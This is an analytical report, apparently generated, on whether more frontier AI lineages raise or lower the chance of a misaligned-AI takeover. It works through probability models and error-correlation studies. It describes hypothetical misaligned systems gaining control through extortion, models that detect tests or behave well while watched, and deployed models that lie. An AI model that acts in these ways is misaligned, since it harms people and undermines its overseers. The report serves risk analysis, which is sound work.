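# Do More Independent Frontier AI Developers Raise or Lower the Risk of a Misalignment Catastrophe?

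## What is being counted, and what would a catastrophe be?

Companies in the United States, China and Europe are separately building the most capable AI systems, and people who fear losing control of such systems disagree about whether this raises or lowers the risk. Some argue that each developer adds another chance of producing a dangerous system, and that rivalry makes them all less careful. Others argue that rival systems and their makers can watch and resist one another, so that no single dangerous system acts unopposed.

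A developer starts a model with *pretraining*, which adjusts the numbers in a very large network, called *weights*, until the network predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, write software and carry out long tasks. The developer can run as many copies of the resulting file as it has chips for. The model's goals emerge from training rather than being written in by the developer, who learns about them mostly by testing how the model behaves. *Alignment* means getting those goals to match what developers and users intend, and testing gives only limited assurance that they do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by a large international group of experts, warned that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

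### Lineages, takeovers and poles

A *lineage* is a line of models that one developer builds from its own pretraining runs, together with their successors and copies. OpenAI's GPT models are one lineage and Anthropic's Claude models are another. The *frontier* consists of the systems at or near the highest capability any AI system has reached at the time, so a lineage that stops improving can drop out of it as others advance.

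A *misaligned system* pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Ordinary unreliability does not meet this definition. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports a 59% "hallucination rate" for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at its highest effort setting. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. This defect may be expensive, but a wrong guess about a date does not suggest that the model has a goal its developers and users would reject.

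A *takeover* happens when an AI system, or several together, gain control that humans cannot reverse. This would be the case if a system held so much money, computing power or armed force that nobody could shut it off. A system that breaks into a company's servers but is shut off by engineers the next morning has caused only an incident. The catastrophe considered here is a takeover by misaligned systems, whether it kills people quickly or only leaves them with no say in what happens next. Even a single forecast can be very uncertain about how soon AI will be capable of this. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of his weekly newsletter, that AIs able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, and then that they might not.

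In a *unipolar* world one AI system or project holds decisive power, while in a *multipolar* world several hold comparable power. When Elon Musk launched his own AI company in 2023, he spoke against "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI" (Fortune, 2023). Both words describe how power is spread, so a world with ten lineages is still unipolar if one of them is far enough ahead.

### Developers, lineages and running copies

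Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in an Indian newspaper, counted 44 major models that four American companies had released in 2026 by November 18: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. An argument about independent chances of disaster clearly shouldn't use the number of models, but the number of companies may be roughly right.

Some of the 44 models are hardly separate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup from a technical site, describes them as one underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has vetted. If pretraining had left an unwanted goal in one, the other would very probably have it too.

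Other cases are less clear. Google added Argon to its Gemini 4 range in October and completed the range with Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in November. Outsiders mostly cannot tell which of a company's models came from the same pretraining run. Even where the runs differ, the same staff choose the data and apply the same alignment methods, so it makes sense to treat one developer's model families as a single lineage unless there is evidence that it built them independently.

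Some companies build on another developer's model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, which makes it an *open-weight* model, anyone with the hardware can run it or train it further. Cognition, an American maker of coding tools, trained its SWE-2.1 coding model on top of an open-weight base from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, a news aggregator. This adds a developer but not a new lineage. Further training can add or remove faults, though, so the derived model is not quite a copy of its base.

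*Distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on text written by a different model, also blurs the line. In 2023 a Stanford group made a small assistant, Alpaca, by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, from which Alpaca got much of its manner. Developers may also use distillation for much larger models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek does its own pretraining, so it counts as a lineage, but a lineage trained partly on a rival's outputs may have picked up some of the rival's faults. Researchers have begun to measure how often rival models fail in the same way.

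The number of running copies is another separate quantity. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026), a Japanese weekly digest, relays Alphabet's figure that the interface customers use to access Google's models handles about 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, which must require a great many copies running at once. Since copies of one model share the same weights, a thousand more of them add almost nothing to the number of independent chances that a lineage is misaligned, but they could do considerably more harm if the lineage were misaligned and the copies worked together.

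We can count the organisations making decisions, the separately trained model lines, and the running instances. Rivalry and carelessness depend on the number of organisations, while independent failure depends on the number of separately trained lines. The capacity to act depends heavily on the number of running instances.

### The frontier in late 2026

The table lists the main lineages near the frontier in November 2026, with scores from two rankings. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Arena is a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for their favorite. The Arena scores come from the weekly table in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The Arena column gives each developer's best entry, which is sometimes an older model than the one in the second column. A dash means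 there is no comparable score.

| Lineage and developer | Leading model | Intelligence Index v5 | Arena, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic, US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 1506 |
| GPT (OpenAI, US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | outside the top ten |
| Gemini (Google, US) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 1527 |
| Muse (Meta, US) | Muse Wonder | – | 1511 |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, US) | Grok 4 series | – | – |
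| Kimi (Moonshot AI, China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 1488 |
| Qwen (Alibaba, China) | Qwen4-Max | – | 1484 |
| GLM (Z.ai, China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 1482 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek, China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | – |
| Mistral (Mistral AI, France) | Mistral Large 4 | – | – |

The top three are within five points of one another on the index; the 65 for Fable 5.2 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Arena's voters ranked the developers differently, with Google first and no OpenAI model in the top ten. But they were judging which answer they liked, which is only loosely related to what a system could do if it turned against people.

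A second composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In October, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models each scored 169 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, reported that both leaders had reached about 174 by late November. Epoch AI has found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of 8 points, or about four months. At that rate, Google's three-point deficit in October was about six weeks.

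The followers' measured lag depends on the test. In cybersecurity, the skill that probably matters most for a takeover, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), looking back on 2025, found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely." Yet when Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight entry, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, jumped from 3 points to 12. The new version relies mostly on private or held-out questions, so the old public tests may have overstated the followers' abilities. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal.

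The order at the top also changes often. On September 4 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai as well as the two leaders. Within the next ten weeks Google took first place and lost it. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed 17 times since a rival overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

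Under a strict definition, the frontier has three lineages, or perhaps four if Meta is included. A looser definition that allows a lag of about half a year includes most of the table. Mistral is hard to place because the figures published with its October release were its own, and FORSMILE found no outside confirmation of them.

All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can use. Parekh reproduces an OpenAI chart of how well the company's base models predict text, measured as log-perplexity (lower is better). GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 0.76 and an unreleased internal model about 0.73. If a dangerous system appears, it may well appear first inside a company, months before any public table lists it, so outsiders can only estimate the leader's true advantage.

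### What changes and what stays fixed

The question needs a controlled comparison, because the number of lineages has grown over the same years in which everything else about AI has changed. Write *n* for the number of frontier lineages. Write *d* for the difficulty of alignment, meaning the chance that a developer who takes a given amount of care still ends up with a misaligned system. Write *g* for the leader's advantage over the next-best lineage. The question is whether

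P(catastrophe | *n*, *d*, *g*)

rises or falls as *n* grows while *d* and *g* stay put.

Holding *d* fixed avoids blaming competition for dangers that come from systems becoming more capable and harder to align. *g* must also be fixed, because one would otherwise credit the benefits of a shorter lead to the number of developers. GPT-4 had competitors during the year it led, and a dozen more developers two years behind it would have done little to restrain it.

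The care each developer takes and how much rivals watch and resist one another both have to be allowed to vary with *n*. One side claims that rivals make each other careless, and the other side's argument depends entirely on rivals watching and resisting one another. Holding either factor fixed would settle the argument by assumption.

The comparison is artificial because a merger, a ban on chip exports or a decision to publish weights changes several of these quantities at once. The effect of adding a lineage also depends on how many already exist. Adding a second makes a check possible for the first time, which is a bigger change than adding an eleventh to ten.

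### Misaligned systems and people who misuse aligned ones

A system can also do great harm by doing exactly what its user wants. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, distinguished this danger from misalignment in a February 2023 essay quoted by Fortune. He wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could cause grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish "malicious use" from "malfunctions", and place loss of control under malfunctions.

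A higher count may move the two risks in different directions. If a government or a chief executive wants to seize power with obedient AI, successful alignment offers no protection, since it only makes the AI more dependable. A second or third lineage controlled by someone else does offer some protection, and much of the case against concentrated human power rests on that. But more lineages also give malicious outsiders more suppliers to try. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-6 Cyber, but neither restriction helps if a third developer publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good.

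A misaligned system can cause a catastrophe even if its developer has good intentions, because its goals are not the ones the developer meant to give it. Misalignment can also combine with human ambition. A misaligned system might recruit ambitious people, or an ambitious person might train a system to serve him in secret. One argument for having several companies rather than one is that no chief executive can be trusted with so much power, but this does not show that several companies are also safer from their own systems.

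### Two early positions

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, centres on whether one AI system would dominate or several would coexist. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent machine would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and argued that the answer depended largely on speed. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, two projects would be unlikely to get there together, and the winner could form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. If the change took years or decades, there would be room for several. He devoted a chapter to the dangers of such multipolar outcomes, in which competition drives down wages and erodes much of what people value, and he thought that such a world might later become a singleton anyway.

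OpenAI's founders took the other side in a December 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk, a co-founder, described two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number, and said "we want AI to be widespread" (reproduced in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*). Altman objected to a single entity a million times more powerful than any human (quoted in Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI*). Levy asked whether openly shared AI would also empower Dr. Evil. Musk replied that the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor (excerpted by the Future of Life Institute).

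That answer mixed the two dangers together. Altman worried in the same sentence about Dr. Evil getting hold of the one great AI and about that AI going "off the rails" by itself. His remedy was for OpenAI to make whatever it developed available to everyone, which would have given many people one organisation's technology. That could work against Dr. Evil, since others would have the same tools as he did, but it would do much less against a flaw in the technology, since every copy would have the flaw. OpenAI has since stopped publishing the weights of its leading models, and the many AIs of 2026 come mostly from its competitors.

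## Does every additional lineage add another chance of a misaligned system?

Adding developers could raise the total risk even if each is as careful as before. Sotala (2016) argued in *AI risk model*, an early statement of this point, that having more AI projects makes it more likely that at least one fails to contain its system, even if none is careless.

A fuller version of the argument came out of a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked whether the West should merge its AI projects into one or shut down all but the leader. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) They found the answer very unclear, but their best guess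 was that a single project would do more harm than good because it would give too few people too much power. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, replied that they had left out an important argument.

### Draws from an urn

Bostrom compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where one ball may destroy the civilisation that draws it. Scher adapts this comparison by making each ball an AI system, either aligned or misaligned. Nobody knows the proportion of misaligned balls, which depends partly on how good alignment research is. Each project that builds AGI draws one ball, so five projects are more likely than one to draw a misaligned system.

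Additional lineages also add chances of an aligned system, so Scher needs a second premise, that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good. He believes this because he considers extinction and loss of control "offense-favored". If one side tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, he expects the destroyers to win. He argues that people are easy to kill and can't be restored, which won't be true of AIs. A system might get all the power it wanted by credibly threatening a few people and their families. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem easier to use than to stop. He also points out that assassins killed 8% of American presidents in office.

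Scher calls these intuitions, and some are stronger than others. The assassinated presidents are a weak example, since killing a president is far easier than taking over his country, and none of the assassins came to power. Scher himself thinks killing everyone with current technology would be pretty hard. His case rests more on extortion, which could give a system control without killing many people.

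Scher doesn't think it would help much if an aligned system were built first. If another developer builds a misaligned one three months later, the lead makes little difference unless the first developer uses it to stop anyone else from building advanced AI. Most of the defences Scher expects to work would do this by destroying advanced computing infrastructure, controlling who may use it, or banning advanced AI development by treaty.

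### How the urn differs from a race

Scher argues that developers who fear a rival cut corners on safety, which raises the share of bad balls in the urn, and also draw more often. But his argument doesn't depend on racing. Five developers who had never heard of one another and were as careful as possible would still make five draws. *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an extreme case in which a very large number of people could draw, even with little rivalry. This could happen if private individuals could afford enough computing power and unsafe AGI were much easier to build than safe AGI.

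The argument also resembles the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when several well-meaning actors can each take the same irreversible step. Suppose five laboratories have copies of the same virus and each must judge whether publishing its genome is safe. The most optimistic laboratory will publish, and it is also the most likely to be wrong. Adding laboratories widens the spread of opinions and so raises the chance of a bad decision. The remedy is for the laboratories to pool their judgments, since they are all judging the same fact.

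Pooling developers' judgments doesn't remove the risk that each additional system adds. Five developers might all agree, correctly, that each of their systems has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If those risks are independent, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one system is misaligned. Scher advises taking that 5% risk as few times as possible.

A single project could also draw many times. One company that trains five generations of models, each from a new pretraining run, has drawn five times, although its successive models probably share more of their faults than models from five companies would. But with a single project, one body can decide to stop. Scher wants that body to inspect each ball carefully, use any aligned system it finds to improve alignment research, and draw again only when it is quite confident about the next ball.

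Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "centralisation" means. Scher would apply the word to a regulator deciding who may train which models, when and by what methods. Hadshar and Davidson use it only for a world where a single project does pretraining, and they suggest that several projects might need a central body's approval before training much more capable systems. Both sides could probably accept several companies under one strict licensing authority if it worked, but Scher expects attempts at regulation to mostly go poorly.

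### What one bad system can do

Let *p* be the chance that any one lineage turns out misaligned. A lineage is then aligned with chance 1 − *p*, and if the lineages are independent, all *n* of them are aligned with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

P(at least one misaligned) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each lineage independently has a 20% chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 20% with one lineage, 48.8% with three and 67.2% with five. Rival developers share data and methods, so in practice their risks are not fully independent.

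The total risk can rise even as each project becomes safer. Scher made this point about theft, using numbers he said he had made up. In his example, spies have a 50% chance of stealing the model of a single central project. With three projects, the spies must divide their efforts, so their chance against each one drops to 33%, but their chance of stealing at least one model rises to 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. By the same arithmetic, three developers would each have to reduce their risk of misalignment to about 7% to be as safe together as one developer with a 20% risk.

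But the formula only gives the chance that a misaligned system exists somewhere. To get from there to a catastrophe we need to know what one such system could do while the others are aligned. Three simple rules cover the range:

- Under the *weakest-link rule*, one misaligned lineage is enough for catastrophe, and the formula above is the whole answer.
- Under the *majority rule*, catastrophe follows only if more than half of the lineages are misaligned. For three lineages the chance is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.
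- Under the *one-defender rule*, a single aligned lineage is enough to prevent catastrophe. All of them must be misaligned for it to happen, and the chance of that is *p*^*n*.

| Chance of catastrophe | 1 lineage | 3 lineages | 5 lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 20%, weakest-link | 20% | 48.8% | 67.2% |
| *p* = 20%, majority | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| *p* = 20%, one-defender | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
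| *p* = 60%, weakest-link | 60% | 93.6% | 99.0% |
| *p* = 60%, majority | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| *p* = 60%, one-defender | 60% | 21.6% | 7.8% |

With five lineages and a *p* of 20%, the risk under the weakest-link rule is about two thousand times the risk under the one-defender rule, even though the developers are the same in both cases. The choice of rule matters only to the extent that the lineages fail independently. If they all failed or succeeded together, every cell of the table would equal *p*.

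Under the majority rule, adding lineages lowers the risk in the half of the table where *p* is 20% and raises it in the half where *p* is 60%. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the reason in 1785, for juries. A bigger jury is more reliable if each juror is more likely right than wrong, and less reliable if each is more likely wrong than right. Similarly, at 20% most lineages are usually aligned, so adding more makes a misaligned majority rarer. At 60% most are usually misaligned, so adding more makes an aligned majority rarer. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard therefore can't count on aligned systems outnumbering misaligned ones.

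A high *p* also weakens the case for merging projects, at least for merging only some of them, because reducing the number of lineages lowers the risk proportionally more when each lineage is fairly safe. Under the weakest-link rule, if *p* is 60%, going from five lineages to three lowers the risk from 99.0% to 93.6%, which is hardly worth a political fight. If *p* is 5%, the same merger lowers it from 22.6% to 14.3%, a reduction of more than a third.

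The case of two lineages has an exact answer that none of the rules quite gives. Either both are misaligned, with chance *p*², or exactly one is, with chance 2*p*(1 − *p*). Let *q* be the chance that a misaligned system gets its way against an aligned one of equal strength. The total risk is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*. Subtract the risk from a single lineage, which is *p*, and what remains is

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)

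This is negative when *q* is below one half and positive when it is above. So however hard alignment is, a second lineage lowers the risk if an aligned system stops an equally capable misaligned one more than half the time, and raises it if less than half the time. Scher's claim that destruction is easier than protection amounts to saying that *q* is above one half.

### If only one system in ten is aligned

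The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is more likely to survive with many superintelligences than with one, even if most of them are misaligned. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, they suppose that each new AGI has only a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single superintelligence defeated all the others, there would be a 10% chance that it was aligned. With a large population of superintelligences competing and cooperating, about 10% of them would be on humanity's side.

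Their reasons are that a "critical mass" of aligned systems may be enough even if it is far from a majority, and that humans may keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

The expected share of aligned systems is 10% in both endings. With a large population, about a tenth of the systems will almost certainly be aligned, whereas the other ending has a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none are. If the chance of surviving were proportional to the aligned share, the number of systems would make no difference to it. The second ending, with many systems, is better only if the first tenth of the power held by aligned systems is worth much more to humanity than the later tenths.

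Whether a larger population of systems is safer depends on what share of them must be aligned to prevent a catastrophe. If each system is 90% likely to be misaligned and only 5% need to be aligned, a large enough population is almost certainly safe. If 20% need to be aligned, a large enough population almost certainly ends in catastrophe, and a single system with a 10% chance of being aligned would be safer. Adding systems also raises the risk if a majority must be aligned, from 90% with one system to 97% with three and 99% with five. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument therefore needs something close to the one-defender rule, under which one aligned system is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

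They also need many systems. Even under the one-defender rule, three systems at those odds leave a 73% chance that none is aligned, and ten leave a 35% chance. The frontier has three or four lineages, and running more copies of them doesn't add independent chances of getting an aligned system.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that superintelligences that fight one another for a long time could kill people who were never the target. If that is likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single system might be safer. They call their preference for many systems tentative. Sotala had raised the same worry, doubting that people could play AIs off against each other without getting "caught in the crossfire", and thought it more likely that superintelligent systems would manipulate the humans. The comparison with small states is also rather generous, because small states have armies, territory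 and votes in the United Nations, while humans among superintelligences might have nothing that a coalition wants.

The number of surviving systems in this thought experiment can also differ from the number of developers. The first ending has one surviving system, which can happen even if twenty developers started. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think more developers make this ending less likely, because the second system arrives sooner after the first and has more time to defend itself. Their reasoning supports having developers close behind one another more than it supports having many of them.

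### Can one good developer save the rest?

Hadshar replied to Scher that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She didn't find it obvious that adding projects was bad on balance, at least when going from one to two or three. She worried more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

Davidson wrote that if one bad apple can spoil the bunch, it is also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". He listed three ways one responsible laboratory could help everybody. It could find and share an alignment method that keeps working as systems grow more capable. It could produce convincing experiments showing that ordinary training leads to misaligned, power-seeking AI. Or it could work out safe practices that are also commercially viable, which would leave other companies no excuse for not adopting them.

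Davidson's good apple lowers everyone else's *p* before they draw. The slogan sounds like the one-defender rule, but a defender has to beat a misaligned system that already exists. The chance of at least one success follows the same formula as the chance of at least one failure. If each developer has a 20% chance of finding and sharing a method in time, the chance that at least one does so is 20% with one developer and 67% with five.

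This example combines both effects, using invented numbers. It keeps the weakest-link rule and a *p* of 20%, and assumes that a shared method would cut *p* to 2% for everyone. If each developer has a 20% chance of finding the method, the risk is 16.4% with one developer, 27.9% with three and 28.5% with five. Sharing more than halves the risk from five developers, which was 67.2%, but one developer is still safer. If each has a 50% chance, the risks are 11.0%, 11.2% and 11.4%, so the number of developers barely matters. On these assumptions, the benefit Davidson describes can offset most of the added risk Scher describes, provided that discovery is quite likely and the discoverer shares the method.

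Scher doubted that developers would share an alignment method, because it would be valuable intellectual property. In the previous year he had seen no race to the top on safety and little sharing of safety research relevant to products. Of Davidson's three achievements, he gave the alignment method a 75% chance of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk if it happened, the experiments 30% and the safe practices 20%. In his view, after the experiments either a government would step in and stop the other companies, which he counts as centralisation, or the companies would hold back by choice, which might gain one to three years before others caught up.

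Davidson accepted that companies might keep an alignment method to themselves, but he thought that a developer with an aligned AGI could still do a lot without sharing it. The developer could use the system to gather evidence about whether other companies' AIs were aligned, or prove to customers that its own was. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. This is Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's comparison with better odds, and it relies on the same unstated assumption, in this case that two aligned systems could hold off three misaligned ones.

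He also limited his argument to current levels of capability and the next few years, when he thought the good apple would win "by a large margin". Once AI is superhuman, this could easily reverse, because a system might be able to design weapons that end the world. In this report's terms, the right rule may shift from one-defender towards weakest-link as capability grows.

In a separate discussion, Scher gives a reason to expect that drift. He supposes that superintelligent AI would fit about a hundred years of technological progress into five, including many very lethal inventions, and that aligned systems would have to defend against each one in time. If they had a 90% chance of coping with each of five such inventions, they would have only a 59% chance of coping with all five.

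### Learning from earlier failures

The mixture of balls in the urn is fixed, but real developers learn from earlier attempts. People who favor a world of many systems point out that engineers have almost never got anything difficult right on the first try without feedback. Very few people in 2015 foresaw the kind of language model that developers build today, and the alignment researchers of that year would very probably have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its predecessors. A few years of trial and error on earlier models produced methods that work reasonably well. If no single system can take over, a flawed first AGI is only an early attempt that better ones will soon supersede.

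Each additional developer adds less risk if it learns from those before it. Suppose the first draw carries a 20% risk and each later developer halves the risk of the one before, giving 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. Under the weakest-link rule, these five draws carry a total risk of 34%, about half of the 67% if every draw carried a 20% risk. The total levels off near 35% however many developers follow. But it never falls below the 20% of the first draw, because a later success doesn't undo an earlier catastrophe. Later attempts can reduce the total only if earlier failures are survivable, which again depends on how much harm one misaligned system can do.

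Someone also has to notice the failure. Scher mentioned that an advanced misaligned system would probably not misbehave in everyday use, where customers would complain. The next developer can't learn from a system that behaves well until it can safely stop. Davidson agreed that everyday use might show little, but he hoped laboratories would catch such systems carrying out misaligned plans in experiments, and that customers would then prefer an AI less likely to steal from them.

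Learning from repeated attempts doesn't obviously require several developers. One company that trains five models learns from each, and it sees its own failures in more detail than a rival would. The case for separate developers has to be that they try different things, or that one of them would admit a problem another would ignore. Davidson made a similar claim, that closing four of the top five laboratories at random would make convincing evidence of scheming (an AI secretly working against its developers) meaningfully less likely to appear.

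### Where the discussion ended up

Scher told Davidson that he had become more optimistic about experimental evidence, though he expected it to remain murky and disputed. He still rejected Davidson's overall judgment. When they compared notes again in 2025, several companies had released capable models that, in Scher's words, "blatantly lie". Customers, including Scher, complained but kept using them. He took this as modest evidence that companies will deploy misaligned systems and that buyers will prefer a more capable model to a better aligned one. Davidson agreed, and said other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

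That may look like splitting the difference, but it follows from being unsure which rule holds. Let *w* be the probability that the weakest-link rule is true, and let the one-defender rule be true otherwise. The risk is then

*w*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] + (1 − *w*)*p*^*n*

With *p* at 20% and *w* at 30%, one lineage carries a risk of 20%, two carry 13.6%, three carry 15.2% and six carry 22.1%. Risk is lowest with two lineages, and it is higher with six than with one. The second lineage provides nearly all of the protection because it makes it unlikely that every lineage is bad. Each lineage after that adds another chance of a bad one and very little extra protection.

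The number of lineages that minimizes the risk depends on both *p* and *w*. Adding a second lineage lowers the risk if *w* is below 50%, but adding a third helps only if *w* is below *p*. If *p* is 20%, a fourth helps only if *w* is below about 6%. With the same *p* and a *w* of 60%, which leans towards Scher's view, the risk is lowest with one lineage, rising from 20% to 23.2% with two and 29.6% with three.

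## How independent are the lineages in practice?

The risks calculated above for three or five lineages assume that developers fail independently. But in practice, developers train their models on large parts of the public internet, and nearly all of them use the same basic network design, the transformer. They then adjust the models with similar methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. A fault from any of these shared sources could appear in every lineage.

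Models from different developers can also become alike in less visible ways. Distillation can pass one model's habits to a rival's. Researchers who change employers take their methods with them, and a contractor that supplies ratings to several developers could give its raters the same bad instructions for all of them. Shared tests may have the same effect, because if every developer fixes whatever a well-known test finds, the faults it misses will remain in all their models.

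It's hard to say how much each of these causes contributes, because most of the research measures how alike the finished models are.

### Counting shared mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 90% of exam questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of the questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. An older measure called *error consistency* allows for this:

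*k* = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, *k* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) identifies two faults in this measure. It counts two wrong answers as a match even when they differ. It also uses only each model's top choice, so if one model gives the first of two options a 51% probability and another gives it 49%, they count as disagreeing. The paper's replacement, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

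For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. For the expected agreement, let *a* and *b* be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and let every question have *m* options. Independent models would spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so

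expected agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*m* − 1)

The last step is the same as for *k*. If both models assign the right answer a probability of 70% on average and there are four options, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of 0.25. A score of zero means the models agree as much as independent models with the same accuracy would, and a negative score means they agree less.

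Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with other developers' models in the same group, so that models built on one another wouldn't distort the result. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later stages of training are part of the cause. Using a different network design, Mamba, didn't seem to be enough to make models more diverse.

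Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models compared on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the rate was 60%, whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. When 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs, their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

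In their regressions on HELM, coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement on mistakes. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted agreement rises from 60% to about 74%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, a shared company adds 7 points and a shared architecture 8, while the same increase in accuracy adds 5. So having different owners does little to ensure that models make different mistakes, at least among the commercial models on HELM.

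It can also be hard to tell who built a model. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Counting developers would give two here, but the models might well share a lineage.

Three models from different developers also made similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A forecast's error was the probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs. Dropping the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training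 barely changed the average correlation. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise added.

These correlations are weaker evidence that the models think alike than they appear to be, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters who know nothing independently picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the questions came out yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, higher than any of Spiro's pairs. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

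All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is a better sign of a common fault. Human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release varied by subject in much the same way as the models' biases (a correlation of 0.87). The models may have learned their biases from human writing, although the comparison covers only five subjects.

### How much agreement should we expect?

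The random forecasters show how much the result depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this a general objection to both Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues (Nikhil Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors*). The earlier baselines account for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Two models take an exam, and each gets 95% of the easy half right and 45% of the hard half. Within each half, their mistakes are unrelated. Both models are 70% accurate overall, so error consistency is calculated as if they would match on 58% of questions by chance. They actually match on 70.5%, because both do well on the easy half and worse on the hard half. That gives a *k* of 0.30 for two unrelated models.

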